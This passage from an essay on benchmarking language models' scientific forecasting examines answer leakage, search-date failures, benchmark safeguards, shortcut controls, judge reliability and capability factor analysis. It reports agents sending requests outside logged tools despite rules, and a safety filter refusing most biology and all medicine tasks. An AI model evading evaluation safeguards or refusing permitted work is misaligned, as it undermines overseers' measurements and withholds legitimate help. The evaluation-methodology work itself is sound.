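But that boundary is too early for some of the 15 models. OpenAI's documentation gives GPT-5.2 a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. Anthropic's lists training data up to July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. The training data for these models could include papers published in the first four or five months after the boundary. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score, has a declared cutoff of January 2025, so its result is less likely to come from having seen the papers in training.

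GPT-5.2 answered only 20.6% of the questions correctly without background knowledge, so it can't have recalled many of the results. But even a little leakage could distort the comparison with people. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human experts by about 11 questions, and a few remembered papers could account for much of that lead.

Moving the boundary to the latest declared cutoff would help, but declared cutoffs are only approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how GPT-4o, with a declared cutoff of October 2023, normally denied knowing about later events. When the testers told it its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

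News from after a model's training cutoff can also come from the developer's standing instructions. In Anthropic's chat app, the instructions for a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. A model tested through a chat app may therefore have information that was not in its training data.

### Estimating how much leakage raises a score

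A common test for contamination compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this test can indicate contamination where there is none. They tested five leading models only on forecasting questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions than on the newer ones, which an auditor would normally read as contamination.

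The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the weeks after its cutoff than about events a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leakage either, since leakage could be offsetting harder questions. This weakens the evidence from BrainBench's publication dates and from Wu and colleagues' finding that models did only slightly better on scientific advances from before their cutoffs.

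To measure leakage, a tester needs an outside reference, such as the model's training cutoff or a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Without leakage, performance should change gradually over time, so a sudden jump at the cutoff suggests leakage.

SciPredict would suit the two-model method. Suppose a model with an August 2025 cutoff correctly answers 26% of the questions from April to August 2025 and 18% of the later ones, while a model with a January 2025 cutoff correctly answers 27% and 23%. The first model's accuracy falls by 8 points and the second's by 4, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 4 points. This assumes that both models would have declined equally without leakage, and a poorly matched model can make leakage appear where there is none. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, the estimated leakage for a newer model rose to 0.055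 on their scale. With a better-matched model, they found no significant leakage.

Their scale is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a leaked memory moves an honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, the score improves by:

improvement = b₀ × w(2 − w)

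Here b₀ is the score of the honest forecast. Suppose a model would honestly give a 40% chance that the fungus makes tomato roots heavier at moderate salt. The roots were heavier, so its Brier score is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If a vague memory of the paper moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09. A perfect memory would bring it to 0, so the vague one gives three quarters of the possible improvement. Leakage also improves the score most when the honest forecast is bad, which makes it a bigger concern for surprising results.

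Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by deliberately leaking answers. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The two performed about equally on questions whose outcomes were not in the first copy's training data. One exposure to an outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 exposures improved it by 0.063. With 64 exposures, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest.

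The cutoff method also found a jump of 0.052 at the right date in the contaminated copy, but the real improvement on the planted questions averaged only 0.024. The articles mostly reported that events had not happened, so this copy learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump look bigger. A jump can therefore show that there was leakage, but not exactly how much.

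Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed the clearest sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared it with archived forecasts that related models had made before the events, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). But one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions, and the planted experiment suggests the true effect may be smaller. This doesn't undermine Vivalt's economics test, which used GPT-5.5 only on papers from January 2026 onwards.

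A comparison of five other models with a matched one found no significant leakage, but it could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. Some of those tests might have missed even the strongest planted leakage. The questions were about news and public events, so the figures may not apply to laboratory experiments.

### Questions that reveal their answers

A model can sometimes work out an answer from the fact that someone is asking, which is called *logical leakage*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a "no" could not be certain until 2040.

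At least 3.8% of the questions in a data set by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, were settled early in a way that made the answer obvious. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping a question only if they could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test.

Very specific questions can also hint at their answers. Dai and colleagues generated questions from news reports, including one about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Simple classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set, even though it included altered questions with the opposite answer.

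Most questions about a finished experiment don't reveal their answer just by being answerable, because the result is known whichever way it turned out. But the selection of experiments can still give answers away. If researchers are more likely to publish when a treatment works, a model can do well by always predicting that it will. Questions with deadlines, such as whether someone will publish a particular finding by December, are riskier. A question writer who starts from published papers will miss the findings that never appeared, and has to add questions about them deliberately.

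### Searches that return later information

Search engines can limit results by date, but the dates are unreliable. Websites update old pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may have new comments or links beside it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports a search for Nihon Hidankyo limited to the first nine months of 2024. The search returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

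Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. For a scientific question, a modern search engine might likewise rank an obscure old paper highly because later work proved it right. A simple keyword search of a fixed archive would reduce this problem but would probably give worse results.

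*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much a model's forecasts use information from after their supposed date. The method splits the explanation for a forecast into claims and finds the earliest date when each claim could have been public knowledge. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the forecast's supposed date.

The method also weights each claim by its effect on the forecast. It reruns the model with different subsets of the claims and calculates how much each claim changes the prediction on average, which is called its *Shapley value*. If a forecast about the tomatoes depends on three claims with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second comes from after the forecast date, the leakage rate is 30%.

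Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,942 had answers from before all the models' cutoffs and 827 from after them. The table gives the range of leakage rates across the three models.

| What the model could do | Answers from before the cutoffs | Answers from after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with an instruction to ignore later information | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
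| Date-limited search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Date-limited search, with a check on each claim | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

During training, the models could not have learned answers that appeared after their cutoffs. For these answers, the leakage rate was close to zero without search and around 17% with a date-limited search, so nearly all of the leakage must have come from the search results. Testing on answers that postdate the training cutoff therefore gives little protection if the model can use a search engine that leaks them.

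Checking each claim and discarding the leaked ones cut the leakage rate by 83% to 89% on the older questions. It also lowered accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The leakage rate doesn't measure how much leakage inflates a score, because one leaked claim may settle the answer while another adds little. The method also checks only what the model writes down, so if a model remembers a result and justifies it with older evidence, every claim can pass.

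### Safeguards for models that can search

Science Prediction Universe lets agents search the web, and many of the papers behind its public tasks are online. To guard against leaked answers, Tu and colleagues keep the measured values in a separate system that has no internet connection and that the agent can never access. They also give the experiments neutral labels and list them in random order. Submitting the experiments in that order scores only 0.03 on average, so the order doesn't reveal the answers.

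The second safeguard is a set of rules that forbid agents to look up or recall the results. Agents must also search through tools that record every request, and must stop if they come across a forbidden result. The rules seem to influence behaviour, since 20 of 145 repeat runs by GPT-6 Astra stopped as the rules require. But the search tools don't block any requests, and nearly a quarter of all scored runs made at least one request outside these tools, usually to download software.

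Tu and colleagues also scan the tools' output for the source paper's title or identification number. The scan flagged 110 of the 1,300 runs on public tasks. On the same tasks, 41% of the flagged runs and 42% of the others beat the chance threshold. Flagged runs scored 0.053 higher than other runs by the same configuration, after allowing for how well the other configurations did on the task. The evidence for this difference is borderline, and even if it is real, it would raise the overall average by less than 0.005 because so few runs were flagged.

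This comparison is reassuring about search but gives little evidence about memory. A flag means that an identifier appeared on the screen, but an agent can recall a result without seeing one. The rules require agents to report any results they remember, and 42% of the reports mentioned a recollection. These runs scored about the same as the others on the same tasks. However, a model may not be able to tell what it remembers from what it has worked out, so self-reports can't settle whether memory affected the scores.

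The fourth safeguard is the set of 16 private tasks, whose results nobody has published.

### Unpublished results and registered forecasts

Testing models on unpublished experiments is the strongest check available, because it doesn't depend on a declared training cutoff, the dates a search engine gives or truthful answers from the model. The better-than-chance rankings on the private tasks are therefore good evidence that the models can make real predictions, and the public tasks alone could not have provided that evidence.

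The drawback of the private tasks is their small number. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra's average has a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.49 on the 100 public tasks, but 0.06 to 0.53 on its 12 scored private tasks. If new private tasks varied as much as the existing ones, Tu and colleagues would need about 200 of them to match the precision of the public result. For now, there are too few to show that any configuration is better than another.

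Larger private tests would be expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on 405 questions, about $830 per question, even though other researchers had already run and published the experiments. A private test also needs laboratories willing to hold back their results. Once they publish, the tasks lose the advantage of being private, and until then outsiders can't check the answers.

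Scientists have long used blind tests of this kind. In CASP, a recurring challenge for predicting protein structures, the organisers withhold measured structures while research groups and automated programs submit predictions. This prevents the answers from leaking, but the predictions can still be made after the experiment.

ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's questions, keeps an archive of forecasts that models made in advance of public events. For experiments, the closest equivalent is CT Open's live competition on clinical trials, although many of its trials are nearly complete when the forecasts are due.

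A laboratory could build a similar archive by asking a model for a forecast whenever it plans an experiment and saving the answer with a date. The archive would include experiments that failed or were never published, so the choice of questions would not depend on publication. After the results came out, testers could compare the saved forecasts with a newer model's answers to the same questions, much as Zhang and Stadie did with GPT-5.5, to see whether training on the papers had improved the newer model's answers.

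## Checking that the question format does not produce the score

A model that has never seen a result can still answer a question about it correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if three of the four options in a botany question are absurd, a model can choose the fourth without knowing any botany. Testers look for such shortcuts by removing part of the question. If a model does just as well without the part it should need, its score does not measure the intended ability.

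| Shortcut | Example from the tomato study | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminating weak options | Only one option is plausible | Show the options without the question, or ask the question without the options |
| Spotting the edited text | The false abstract has a clumsy phrase where the editor changed the result | Show only the changed sentences, or have the editor reword the real abstract too |
| Preferring the more typical sentence | "Heavier roots" is a commoner phrase than "lighter roots" | Show only the changed sentences, or put them in another study's abstract |
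| Extending an obvious trend | Roots get steadily lighter as salt increases, so the model sorts the pots by salt | Score a simple rule that sorts by salt, or leave such series out |

### What the BrainBench controls rule out

Luo and colleagues used two of these controls on BrainBench, where models choose between a real abstract and one with an altered result. In one control, they gave the models only the sentences that contained an alteration, without the background or methods. In the other, they surrounded the result sentences with text from other studies in the same area of neuroscience.

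The accuracies appear only in a chart, but their order is clear. The models did best with the study's own background and methods, worse with text from other studies, and worst with no surrounding text. General neuroscience text therefore helped, but less than the details of the particular study.

The drop in accuracy rules out the simplest shortcuts as the main explanation. If a clumsy phrase or an unusual sentence were enough to identify the false abstract, the models would have done nearly as well with the sentences alone. But the drop doesn't rule out a shortcut that depends on the rest of the abstract. An editor may have changed one sentence and missed another that contradicts it, and a model could spot that contradiction only by seeing both.

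The kind of edit may also affect the score. Luo and colleagues chart three abstracts word by word. In two of them, the editors mostly swapped opposites such as "lower" and "higher", and the model preferred the real version by a narrow margin. In the third, the edits included changing "chemogenetic" to "electrophysiological" and "palatability" to "diversity", and the margin was much wider. Three abstracts are too few to establish a pattern, but testers could check for one by comparing accuracy on edits that reverse a finding's direction with accuracy on edits that replace a term.

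The controls also don't rule out that a model scores well by picking the result the researchers hoped for, since most published results are successes. This strategy requires information about what they hoped to find, which the background often contains. Removing or replacing the background would therefore lower the model's score whether it was using knowledge of the brain or just predicting success.

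A model that always predicts success can't help a laboratory choose among ten experiments, because it would predict that all ten will work. Testers could measure this bias by scoring the studies that confirmed the researchers' expectations separately from those that didn't. Such a model would do very well on the first group and far worse than chance on the second.

### Reading probabilities and asking for an answer

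A base model has only been pre-trained, while a chat model has also been post-trained. BrainBench compares six base models with their chat versions. The base models did better, and so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). The smaller TinyLlama showed the same pattern, with its chat version scoring five percentage points lower.

Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation hinders its scientific inference. But a chat model could know as much as its base model and still do worse when scored by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pre-training teaches. Post-training rewards good responses instead, and may change the model's probabilities in ways that have nothing to do with neuroscience.

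Asking the chat models to choose would help test this, but it would also change the task. When testers read probabilities, the model processes each abstract separately, so it can't compare the two, favour whichever comes first or refuse to answer. When testers ask for an answer, the model sees both abstracts and can reason about the biology or look for signs of editing. Its choice may also depend on the order of the abstracts.

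Because of order effects, Wen and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered a pair correctly in both orders. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% on 600 pairs of AI research ideas before any extra training or help from related papers. It may still have given the right answer more than half the time, because a pair earns no credit if the answer changes with the order. Suppose a model is right in both orders on 42 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 30, and changes its answer on 28. It scores 42%, although 56% of its individual answers are right.

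### Multiple choice, written answers and numbers

The table shows some of the SciPredict scores that Sehwag and colleagues report for each question format, without background knowledge.

| Test-taker | Multiple choice (162 questions) | Free-form (131) | Numerical (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% |
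| Human experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% |
| Random guessing | 25–33% | Varies by question | Varies by question |

Random guessing would score between 25% and 33% on questions with three or four options, if each has one correct option. The experts scored no higher. Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead over the experts was 20 questions, about 16 of them multiple-choice, so the lead comes mostly from the format in which guessing and elimination help most.

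One of the published examples shows how elimination could work. Researchers fired lasers at a copper foil to create shock waves and measured how the copper absorbed X-rays. One option says the shocks were uneven, but the question says the lasers were set up to produce uniform shocks. The other three options differ in how two features of the X-ray spectrum move:

- Both features shift towards blue.
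- Both features shift towards red.
- One feature shifts towards blue and the other doesn't move.

The first option is correct, and it differs from each of the others in only one respect, as if someone had written the others by altering it. A test-taker could choose it from that pattern without knowing any plasma physics. Testers could find out how often this works by giving models the options without the questions.

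Sehwag and colleagues used the opposite control. They turned the multiple-choice questions into free-form ones, and accuracy fell for nearly every model. This is cleaner evidence about format than the fall in scores from LAB-Bench to LABBench2, because the questions also changed between those two benchmarks.

Some of the fall comes from losing lucky guesses when the options are removed. Suppose every question has four options, and Gemini 3 Pro can answer some questions without them and picks at random on the rest. To score 36.2%, it would need to be able to answer about 15% without the options. Removing them could therefore lower its score from 36% to 15% without any loss of ability. A larger fall would suggest that the options had helped in other ways.

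The chance of guessing the right answer to a free-form question varies from question to question. One question is whether palladium oxide is the active catalyst in a reaction that releases hydrogen, and its rubric requires only that the answer give palladium oxide no direct role. A coin toss would get that right half the time. The question about fear in mice has seven criteria, and someone who guessed "increase", "decrease" or "no change" separately for each would meet all seven about once in 2,187 attempts.

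The chance level for a numerical question depends on what the guesser already knows. One question is about a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei, and any answer from 0.25 to 0.40 counts as correct. Someone who knew only that the ratio was between 0 and 1 would be right 15% of the time by picking a number in that range at random. The experts' average across all numerical questions was below 15%.

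Free-form scores are also low partly because an answer gets no credit unless it is fully correct. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro's free-form score rises from 22.4% to 37.7%, slightly above its multiple-choice score, and the experts' rises from 22.1% to 36.1%. Sehwag and colleagues' finding that multiple-choice questions are much easier therefore depends partly on this all-or-nothing marking.

### Surface cues in research ideas

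Wen and colleagues also checked whether their trained system relied on surface cues to pick the better of two AI research ideas. Both ideas in a pair come from the results of the same paper. Researchers tend to publish a new method when it beats older ones, so a system could score well by always choosing the newer idea. A paper may also describe its own method in more detail than competing methods. Wen and colleagues therefore summarised each competing method from the paper that introduced it, and removed dates from the descriptions.

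The system's accuracy differed little between pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where the older one did. It slightly favored ideas with longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI, to the losing ideas did little to make the system choose them.

To find less obvious cues, Wen and colleagues had a language model look at small samples of pairs and suggest how the ideas the system preferred differed from those it rejected. They tested 289 of these suggestions. If a cue had no influence and the pairs were equally hard, the system's accuracy would be the same whether or not the cue favoured the winner. It averaged 81.3% when the cue favoured the winner and 68.5% when it didn't.

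Wen and colleagues flagged a cue if accuracy fell below 62% on the pairs where the cue didn't favour the winner. They flagged 34 cues and cleared 255. A cleared cue can still have a sizeable effect on accuracy. For a cue about designs tailored to particular data or tasks, accuracy was 83.2% when the cue favoured the winner and 64.6% when it didn't.

The paper's abstract is too broad when it says that the system does not exploit superficial features such as an idea's complexity. This is roughly true of mathematical complexity, where the two accuracies were 79.7% and 73.8%, but the flagged cues include a preference for ideas that are more complex or more specialised in general.

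Some of these preferences may be sensible, since a method designed for a task may well do better on it. Even for the flagged cues, accuracy averaged 61.3% when the cue didn't favour the winner, so no single cue explains the system's success. Wen and colleagues also trained the older GPT-3.5 Turbo the same way, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They argue that it would have improved more if the questions had an easy shortcut. A stronger model could still combine many weak cues, and they accept that they can't rule out reliance on irrelevant features.

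The untrained GPT-4.1 was easier to mislead. When Wen and colleagues gave it only the abstracts of related papers, it tended to favour older ideas, and its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 38.8%. Summaries of the full papers reduced this tendency and raised accuracy to 53.0%.

### When another model marks the answers

A program can easily check multiple-choice and numerical answers, but free-form answers need a judge. SciPredict uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, including for Gemini 3 Pro's own answers. Sehwag and colleagues repeated the marking with GPT-5.2 and found no statistically significant difference in the scores.

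That is somewhat reassuring, but both models may make the same mistakes. They could also have similar averages but disagree about particular answers. For example, two judges could each accept 22 of 100 answers, with only 11 in common. Gemini 3 Pro leads the experts by less than one free-form question, so a single marking error could reverse the lead.

A judge's small errors add up when an answer must meet every criterion. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer would pass a one-criterion rubric 95% of the time but a seven-criterion rubric only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). The judge would therefore lower the scores of good answers most on the questions with the longest rubrics.

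Rubrics can also be unclear. In the question about a beam of cold atoms, one criterion is that the trap's power has little effect on temperature. If an answer predicts that the temperature will "rise slightly", two careful markers might disagree about whether it meets this criterion.

Comparing a model judge with human experts is more informative than comparing it with another model. Agreement seems to depend on how much judgement the marking takes. SourceVerify nearly always agreed with human reviewers about whether a reference was real, but in the 2026 study of claim smoothing, GPT-5 gave the same score as a researcher only 56% of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other about as often, so replacing the model with a human marker won't make the scores much more consistent.

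### Trends, rejected files and refusals

Science Prediction Universe uses a program, rather than a model judge, to compare each agent's ranking of experiments with the measurements, and the same file always gets the same score. But people still decide which experiments to include and how to score a run that produces no usable ranking. These decisions can change which model comes first.

Tu and colleagues tried to leave out series with steady trends. This puts agents that usually assume such trends at a disadvantage, and those agents might rank higher on a more ordinary mix of experiments. Tu and colleagues could instead have kept these series and reported the score of a simple trend-following rule beside the agents' scores.

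In 94 of the 1,300 public runs, the agent ranked the experiments but put the ranking under the wrong label or in the wrong part of the file. The program rejected these files and scored them −1, the same as an exactly reversed ranking. Rejecting a ranking that would have scored 0.42 lowers the agent's score on that task by 1.42 points. Ten such rejections in 100 tasks would lower its average by about 0.14.

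Tu and colleagues recovered all 94 rankings that had been rejected for formatting errors, without changing the order of any experiment. This moved Claude Opus 5 from ninth place to second on the public and private tasks combined. The recovered rankings were about as accurate as the same agents' accepted ones, so the formatting errors did not indicate poor scientific predictions.

The way refusals are scored affects the results even more. A safety filter for biological risk stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69. If each run without a valid file counts as −1, Claude Opus 5.5 averages −0.329 and comes second from last, above Claude Fable 5.1. If refusals and other runs without a usable ranking are left out, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 0.486 over the public and private tasks and comes first.

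Even if a refusal counted as 0, the average score of a random ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 would average about 0.22 on the public tasks. That would still be near the bottom, because the score would measure willingness to answer along with accuracy.

There is little sign that leaving out refusals inflated Claude Opus 5.5's score by removing the hardest tasks. The other agents scored only 0.023 lower on the tasks it did not complete than on the ones it did, a difference small enough to be chance. It also came first on the 28 tasks that every agent completed. The score that excludes refusals is therefore the better guide to how well it predicts. A medical laboratory would also need to know the refusal rate, because the model refused every medicine task.

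## Evidence on whether the three capabilities are separate

Tests of recall, faithful reading and prediction give the model different inputs, but the three capabilities may still depend on one underlying ability. Researchers could call them separate in at least four senses.

| Sense of "separate" | Example of evidence | Why the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Different scores | A model gets 80% on recall and 25% on prediction | The prediction test may just be harder |
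| Weak correlation across models | Models that recall well predict no better than others | Noisy tests weaken correlations |
| Different responses to one intervention | A hint improves prediction but not recall | The recall test may leave less room to improve |
| Different internal mechanisms | Disabling some weights harms recall but not reading | Other models may work differently |

Differences in a model's scores across benchmarks are the weakest evidence that the three capabilities are separate. Gemini 3 Pro got 90% on LABBench2's source-quality questions and 25% on SciPredict, but the gap depends partly on how hard the designers made each set of questions.

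### Crossing capabilities with formats

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) takes the idea from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to study things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits. Similarly, users care whether a model can do mathematics, but a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of that.

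Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same ability or because they share a format. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to distinguish these two causes. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate every test with every other.

Suppose 50 models take tests of recall, reading and prediction, each in a multiple-choice (MC) and a written version. The correlations in this table are invented.

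| | Recall, MC | Reading, MC | Prediction, MC | Recall, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, MC | 0.40 | | | | |
| Prediction, MC | 0.35 | 0.30 | | | |
| Recall, written | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | | |
| Reading, written | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.40 | |
| Prediction, written | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

These results would be evidence that the three capabilities are separate. The two tests of each capability use different formats, but they correlate at 0.80 for recall, 0.75 for reading and 0.70 for prediction. Tests of different capabilities correlate at 0.40 or less, even when they share a format. The next table compares the averages with two other possible outcomes.

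| Pair of tests | Separate capabilities | Format effect only | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, different formats | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Different capabilities, same format | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Different capabilities, different formats | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If format were all that mattered, models' scores on multiple-choice recall would correlate more strongly with their scores on multiple-choice prediction than with their scores on written recall. A researcher who tested recall only by multiple choice and prediction only in writing would find a correlation of 0.25 and might wrongly conclude that the capabilities were separate.

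Noise in test scores can also make one ability look like two. Campbell and Fiske's matrix therefore includes each test's reliability, the correlation between a test and a repeat of itself. If a recall test has a reliability of 0.9 and a prediction test 0.5, their scores would correlate at only √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, even if both measured exactly the same ability.

Existing benchmarks rarely come in matched versions, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the method by grouping benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that didn't rank models reliably. Tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension correlated about as strongly across these groups as within them. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

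Individual answers showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues tested whether giving a model a separate ability score for each of two benchmarks improved predictions of its answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by 0.011 for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning one, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The knowledge benchmark was therefore no easier to tell apart from a reasoning benchmark than two reasoning benchmarks were from each other.

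The exception for summarisation is weak evidence that faithful reading is a separate capability. Both summarisation benchmarks use a score that counts two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, and no other benchmark in the collection does, so the scoring method alone could explain the exception. The score also doesn't check whether a summary keeps the scope and certainty of its source.

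In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. But all the benchmarks that used a language model as judge tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so some of the apparent effect of format may be due to the difference between refusing and reasoning.

### One general factor

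Factor analysis finds a few hidden variables, called factors, that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In recent analyses of language models, one factor explains most of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that this factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds up to two further factors that explain more variation than random data would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. On the creativity tests in *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor also explains most of the variation, at 81.5% across six domains.

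*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a single general factor, but scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks that demand a lot of knowledge, correlate more than that factor explains. The paper attributes the extra correlation to a shared reliance on retrieving knowledge accurately, which would make recall a partly separate capability.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, including AA-Omniscience for recall and AA-LCR for reasoning over long documents. The main sample was 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the standard check supported keeping only that factor.

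When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after adjusting for release dates, the recall and reading tests fell mainly on different factors. AA-Omniscience, the recall test, grouped with tests of multi-step computer work, and AA-LCR, the reading test, grouped with GPQA. This is weak evidence that recall and reading are separate, because AA-Omniscience scores also reflect how readily a model guesses, and GPQA grouped with the reading test even though it also requires knowledge.

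A large general factor doesn't show that the capabilities are the same, either. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Language models have likewise improved at almost everything over time, and release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's first factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of that drop is very uncertain. In older leaderboard data, Kearns found that the dominant factor seemed to reflect model size.

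Zhu also tested whether one overall score is enough to predict how models do on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks of work-like tasks, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with simple linear methods but worse with tree-based ones, which fitted the data less well. A single score therefore captures most of the differences between models, but probably not all.

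A factor analysis that includes a test of scientific prediction is hard to find. Neither Zhu's benchmarks nor those of Desai and colleagues include one, so their results can't show whether prediction is separate from recall or reading. Zyskind found that the reporting gap tended to be larger in more capable models, which is a better sign that faithful reporting can diverge from general ability.

Testing prediction the same way would take many models, and Science Prediction Universe has results for only 12. If those models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 with their scores on a recall test, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

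### Interpreting experiments and choosing the next one

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions, shows a gap between two skills within the same tasks. Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, published it in September 2026. It is unrelated to LAB-Bench and LABBench2. It has 20 tasks built from real records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records the laboratory had when it faced a decision and has to say what to do next. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, which depend on what the laboratory actually decided.

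Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with intervals of roughly seven or eight points either side. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something is, such as what a measurement represents, and 21% for criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The company's claim that agents "excel" at interpreting previous experiments is too strong for a pass rate of 47%.

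Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint about each. Each hint pointed to evidence the model already had, without stating the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In one task, a compound had strongly activated a signalling pathway before cells died, and nobody had tested whether the pathway caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With the hint, GPT-6 Astra's score on that task rose from 4 to 15 of the 20 criteria. On another task, the hint corrected the central decision but raised the total score only from 35% to 40%.

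The hints are good evidence that the model had the necessary knowledge and could use it when told what to look for. Getting five corrections out of five is unlikely to be chance, since all the agents had failed those decisions. But someone who knew the answers wrote the hints, and in the example above the hint supplies the principle for choosing between experiments the agents had already proposed. Knowing that principle is a large part of the skill being tested. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

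Twenty tasks, with one run per agent, are too few to estimate how large the gap between interpreting and choosing is in general. The roughly 400 criteria are less informative than 400 separate questions, because one early mistake can fail several criteria in the same task. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that models lack this skill, because it offers to produce tasks like these for AI developers. It reworked tasks that an AI solver completed easily, which lowers the scores, and it keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check them.

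Choosing an experiment also differs from predicting its result. A scientist may run a test because its outcome is uncertain or because it is cheap, and the laboratory's own choice may have been one of several good ones. LabBench therefore doesn't measure prediction itself, though it suggests that the ability to interpret evidence can be separate from the ability to act on it.

### Removing weights that support recall

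The most direct evidence about mechanisms comes from an experiment on OLMo-2 7B, an open model. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split some of its weights into components and estimated how much small changes to each would affect the model's performance, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Components that matter for only a few texts have a smaller average effect than those that matter for many. Removing the components with small effects from three layers of the network harmed some tasks much more than others.

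| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with a source | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

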